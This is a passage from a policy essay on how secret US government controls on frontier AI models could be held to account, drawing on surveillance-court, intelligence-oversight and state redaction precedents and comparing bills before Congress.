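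But this argument justifies only the secrecy that the classification rules and FOIA allow. An official who follows those rules can claim a democratic mandate, but one who withholds an unclassified rule because he would rather not publicize it can't, unless a FOIA exemption applies. Saying that the secrecy is necessary doesn't give him that mandate, since, as Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, necessity alone does not make executive secrecy legitimate.

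Voters also need to know what a rule says to judge it. Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, four days after the government refused to release the framework. They could vote against a party over the secrecy, but they had no way to judge whether the framework itself was too strict or too weak. They also can't vote against Trump, who signed the order behind it, because he can't run for President again.

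Private briefings for Congress make sense when a document contains secrets that legislators can protect. An unclassified rule contains no such secrets, so restricting it to private briefings protects nothing. Briefings are also a poor substitute for publication, as Section 215 shows. Some members were never offered one, and those who understood the problem couldn't explain it to their voters.

Officials have already shown the framework to many companies, which weakens the argument that publishing it would cause harm. An adversary with a source in one of those companies may already know what it says. Publication would still spread the contents further, but the added danger is smaller than it would be for a document that had never left the government. Sharing the framework with selected companies does not help the smaller developers and voters who still cannot read it.

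The White House could keep its framework easy to revise without keeping it secret. It could publish the seven pages as a dated, provisional document and replace them whenever the models change. Officials might have a better reason for secrecy than danger, since AI changes quickly and a private framework is easy to update. A published definition could be out of date within months, and companies might hold officials to its exact words. That concern is fair for detailed regulations, which can take years to write.

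## How can a secret control be held to account?

A government can keep an order secret from the public and still let someone outside the issuing office check it. It can publish the rule and put the evidence in a classified annex, notify Congress, open its files to inspectors and outside experts, set an expiry date, or publish the order later. The US surveillance court has used several of these measures since 2015. Outside lawyers have rarely appeared there but have changed some results, and the court's published opinions have given Congress facts it lacked. Three bills before Congress would apply some of these measures to AI models.

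### Outside lawyers in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. From 1979 to 2012 the government made about 34,000 applications and the court refused 11. The judges were less compliant than this suggests, because they often asked for changes before ruling. Judge Reggie Walton told senators in 2013 that about 24% of applications over one three-month period had changed substantially. But nobody argued against the government, and it secretly collected phone records in bulk for seven years under the court's supervision.

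The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of at least five outside experts who qualify for security clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint one of them as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. The Act also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can, or at least a summary.

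The federal courts' annual reports record four appointments of outsiders in the second half of 2015, none in 2017 and nine in 2018, when the court dealt with 1,318 applications. Most applications concern one suspect and raise no new legal question, so the low numbers don't prove that judges were avoiding outsiders. In three matters in 2017, the court told the government it was considering an appointment. Each time, the government dropped the application or changed it so that it no longer raised a new question, which suggests that the prospect of facing an opponent restrained officials.

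The outside lawyers had a clear success in 2018, when they argued that the FBI's rules for searching communications collected under section 702 were inadequate. Section 702 lets the government intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and it also picks up some Americans' messages. Judge James Boasberg largely agreed with the lawyers, and an appeals court upheld the main part of his ruling in 2019. The FBI then had to keep proper records of its searches for Americans and write down a reason before reading what it found.

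The 2015 reform did not help Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first campaign. The court approved four applications to monitor him in 2016 and 2017, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. No outside lawyer had taken part. The law gave the court little reason to appoint one, because the applications raised no new legal question and the errors were about facts. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring outside lawyers into more of the sensitive cases and show them more evidence, but the bill never became law.

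An order about an AI model would almost always raise a new legal question, so a similar rule would bring in an outside lawyer more often. The lawyer would also need technical help. In June, Anthropic responded to the government by trying the reported bypass on eight other models, which a lawyer could not have done alone. The 2015 Act also allows the court to appoint technical experts.

Britain has used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, since 1997. They see the secret evidence but normally can't discuss it with the person they represent. In 2009 the country's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must receive enough information to instruct their advocates properly. Under the same rule, the government would probably have to tell an AI developer which safeguard had failed.

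### A public rule with a secret annex

In February 2015, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that GCHQ had broken human rights law for years by receiving data intercepted by the NSA, because the rules protecting people in Britain were secret. The tribunal held that the arrangement had become lawful in December 2014, after the government disclosed a short summary of the rules during the case. GCHQ did not have to reveal its sources or methods.

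An annex can also grow until it contains the rule itself. Dakota Rudesill counted US statutory provisions that purport to give classified text the force of law, and they show how easily this happens. A sensible limit would let an annex hold evidence, test questions and technical details, but no duty that binds a company or the public.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 does not itself define a covered frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners, which prevents anyone from assessing whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network could then check whether it qualified and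 ask why a rival was admitted first. Publication would pose little security risk, because the criteria would describe the partners' work without revealing a model's abilities.

### Telling Congress, and letting inspectors in

Since 1991, a President who approves a covert operation abroad has had to sign a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally in advance. In exceptional cases, the President may tell only eight senior members of Congress. Congress wrote these rules after the Iran–Contra affair, in which President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986 and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales that November from press reports.

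The law on military cyber operations is a closer model for AI. The Defense Secretary must notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, so the notice doesn't delay it. In June 2026, by contrast, members of Congress had to ask Lutnick for his evidence six days after his letter.

The section 215 programme showed the limits of private briefings, but notifying a committee of an order still creates a dated record that officials can't easily rewrite. Even if the committee shows no interest at the time, a new chair under a later majority will know which papers to request.

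Inspectors general can check facts that legislators have no time to examine. When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's national security letters. His staff went through 77 case files and found that 17 (22%) contained possible violations that the FBI had not identified. The public version of his 2007 report revealed this without naming the people under investigation.

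An inspector general would find the framework for AI models harder to investigate, because the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security lead it. The law lets the heads of all three stop their inspectors general's work on some national security matters, though Congress must be told. The head of Commerce, which sent the June letter, does not have that power. Inspectors general also risk dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

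### Expiry dates, late publication and statistics

An expiry date forces officials to justify a power again. It works better when someone other than the officials who use the power decides whether to renew it. Invention secrecy orders expire every year, and the agencies that requested them renew nearly all of them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also expires, but only Congress can renew it.

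The surveillance court's opinions have helped Congress with those votes. In May 2023 the government published an opinion from April 2022, in time for the debate over renewing section 702, which was due to expire that December. The opinion revealed that the FBI had misused a database containing section 702 data more than 278,000 times. The FBI had searched for people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress extended section 702 briefly, then renewed it in April 2024 with a ban on most searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. A stricter proposal to require a warrant before searching for Americans failed in the House by a vote of 212 to 212.

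Statistics can reveal a problem without disclosing individual cases. In 2022 the Director of National Intelligence published the FBI's first count of its searches of section 702 data for information about Americans, which came to as many as 3.4 million in a year. A revised counting method later reduced that figure to just under 3 million and gave about 119,000 for the following year. The FBI had started to change its search system before the first count appeared, so publication doesn't explain the whole drop.

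The government could publish how many AI models it reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how often it asked for a delay or a change. But there are only about five frontier laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If officials announced that one of four reviews last quarter had led to a long delay, people could compare launch dates and guess which model it was. Annual figures would make this harder, and the risk hardly matters for models already on sale. The government has in effect already released one such statistic, because its index in the lawsuit over the framework lists the messages about trusted partners without naming a developer.

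### Evaluators with clearances

Cleared reviewers can check the parts of a secret control that officials ask them to examine, but open research also finds problems that nobody asked about. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while officials held spare keys. Its cipher, Skipjack, was classified, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the spare-key system, which the five had not covered in their report. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics quickly found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The full cipher held, as the reviewers had concluded, but its margin of safety was thin.

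Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint as assessors federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

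These centres would be independent of the companies but much less so of the government, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. They would be good at catching a badly designed test, but a centre that relies on defence contracts might hesitate to report that an order had no basis.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with so few laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than the new industry of private assessors that some proposals assume will develop. It also warns that the effectiveness of a testing requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations, because companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go.

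A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These auditors check the developers, but it is harder to find someone who can check the officials.

### The bills before Congress

In June, after it lost two models because of a letter, Anthropic called for a process set out in statute. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, and Anthropic had circulated a draft. The table compares all four, using Hashim and colleagues for the three bills and reporting by The Next Web for Anthropic's draft.

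| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The federal government | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The federal government, which must approve each release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Stronger ones survive |
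| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Hashim and colleagues write that his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would improve accountability, even from the viewpoint of people who dislike licensing, because a company refused a licence under a statute at least knows that it has been refused and by whom.

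The same analysis rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. The act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and would hold developers liable for unintended harm to other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. So for a year or more, the Secretary could halt a model before most of the standards meant to guide that power were in place.

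Their comparison focuses on testing and blocking, and does not go into redactions or appeals. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is specific on those points. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte and co-sponsor Scott Franklin had signed the June questions to Lutnick. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version.

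Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. He must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must name the model, describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", and state the criteria for lifting the order. A final order must also include the facts and main reasons behind the finding. Anthropic received almost none of this information on June 12. The bill also allows an order to be set aside, limited or suspended.

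Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, and any developer releasing a frontier model would have to publish a report at the time. The largest would also publish versions of the assessments that licensed outside organisations write at least every six months. They could black out trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public or national security, but they would have to describe and justify what they removed. The regulator would either receive the full text or be able to demand it.

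Three of the bill's provisions limit what the public can learn. Federal or state law enforcement officials who think a redaction in an assessment is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it, but journalists and rival companies cannot. The assessments the regulator receives are also exempt from FOIA. Finally, a developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can postpone its public report until it releases the model more widely. This makes sense for a two-week preview, but the postponement has no time limit, so the public might never see a report on a model that only trusted partners ever use.

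Anthropic's draft would involve a court before a release is blocked, rather than on appeal. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That is probably true, because Commerce can now act by letter with almost no review by a judge. But this also made the June order so hard to challenge. A hearing need not take long. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government got a temporary ban the day after it sued. The standard of proof is a greater difficulty, because officials who only suspect a catastrophic risk might be unable to show that it is imminent.

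### What developers may black out

State laws already require some publication. California, New York and Illinois have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also permits redactions for purposes such as protecting trade secrets and public safety.

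These rules are a useful model because readers can see that something has been withheld and roughly why. The secret is therefore shallow, meaning that outsiders know it exists, when it might have been deep. The weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether its own redactions are justified, and a company that has failed a safety test has an obvious incentive to call the details sensitive.

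State law can't do much about a secret federal order. If federal law forbids a developer to mention something, the California rule lets the developer leave it out and keep the explanation vague. But if a federal review is neither classified nor subject to a duty of silence, the developer needs one of the other grounds, such as cybersecurity, to leave it out of a required document.

Congress could still override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that included a three-year ban on state laws about AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

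### The June order, rewritten

When Lutnick acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, the law could have required him to issue a public order stating its legal basis, with a classified technical annex, and to notify Congress within three days. It could also have made the control expire after 30 days and required him to publish the evidence 90 days after the control ended.

On the evening of June 12, Commerce could have published a page that named the two models, cited the same two legal grounds as the real letter, and listed what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. The page could have included one sentence explaining that officials believed foreign military intelligence services could use a bypass of the safeguards. Lawyers could then have examined the legal grounds immediately, instead of guessing until the letter leaked. Lutnick had to write down his legal grounds anyway, so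 this would have taken perhaps an hour longer. Attackers would have learned that a bypass existed, but Anthropic disclosed that the same day in its own statement.

The annex goes to cleared staff at Anthropic, who no longer have to work out which bypass alarmed the government. Officials might struggle to write it on a Friday afternoon, so the law could let them send it up to two working days later, as BIS already does with the written version of a notice given by phone. If officials classified the bypass itself, Anthropic's uncleared and foreign engineers could not help to fix it. The annex should therefore contain only the intelligence about foreign armies, and officials should describe the bypass to Anthropic separately, in confidence.

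By June 15, the committees responsible for export controls and intelligence have both documents. Their members can ask about other models with the same weakness three days before the real letter, which contained twelve questions. But more people now know the secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and copies in Congress could attract them too. Members could read the annex in a secure room without taking it away.

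An expiry date of July 12 would not have brought the models back any sooner, because Commerce lifted the control on June 30. But it would have weakened Commerce's position afterwards, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions and would have needed a new finding to do so. With the conditions for return already public, he would also have found it harder to ask for promises about future models. If Anthropic had not fixed the bypass by July 12, officials would have had to write a second finding, which takes little work when they already have the evidence.

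Commerce publishes the evidence on September 28, after removing intelligence sources and any attack technique that still works. Outsiders can then judge whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get from the eight other models. If the technique works on another company's model, officials withhold it until that company has fixed the flaw.

| Device | Main gain in June | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
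| Public legal basis | Lawyers could test it at once | About an hour |
| Classified annex | Anthropic would know what to fix | Up to two working days; fewer engineers if officials classify too much |
| Notice to Congress | Earlier and better questions | More people who could leak |
| 30-day expiry | A new finding before any renewed control | Repeated paperwork if the danger lasts |
| Later publication | An answer to the dispute over the bypass | Some risk to other models with the same weakness |

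None of this would have had a judge consider whether a prompt exports a model, because the control ended 12 days before it would have expired. A law could solve that by letting a developer challenge an order for some months after it ends. If the developer declined to do so to stay on good terms with the government, the court could appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance to argue the case.
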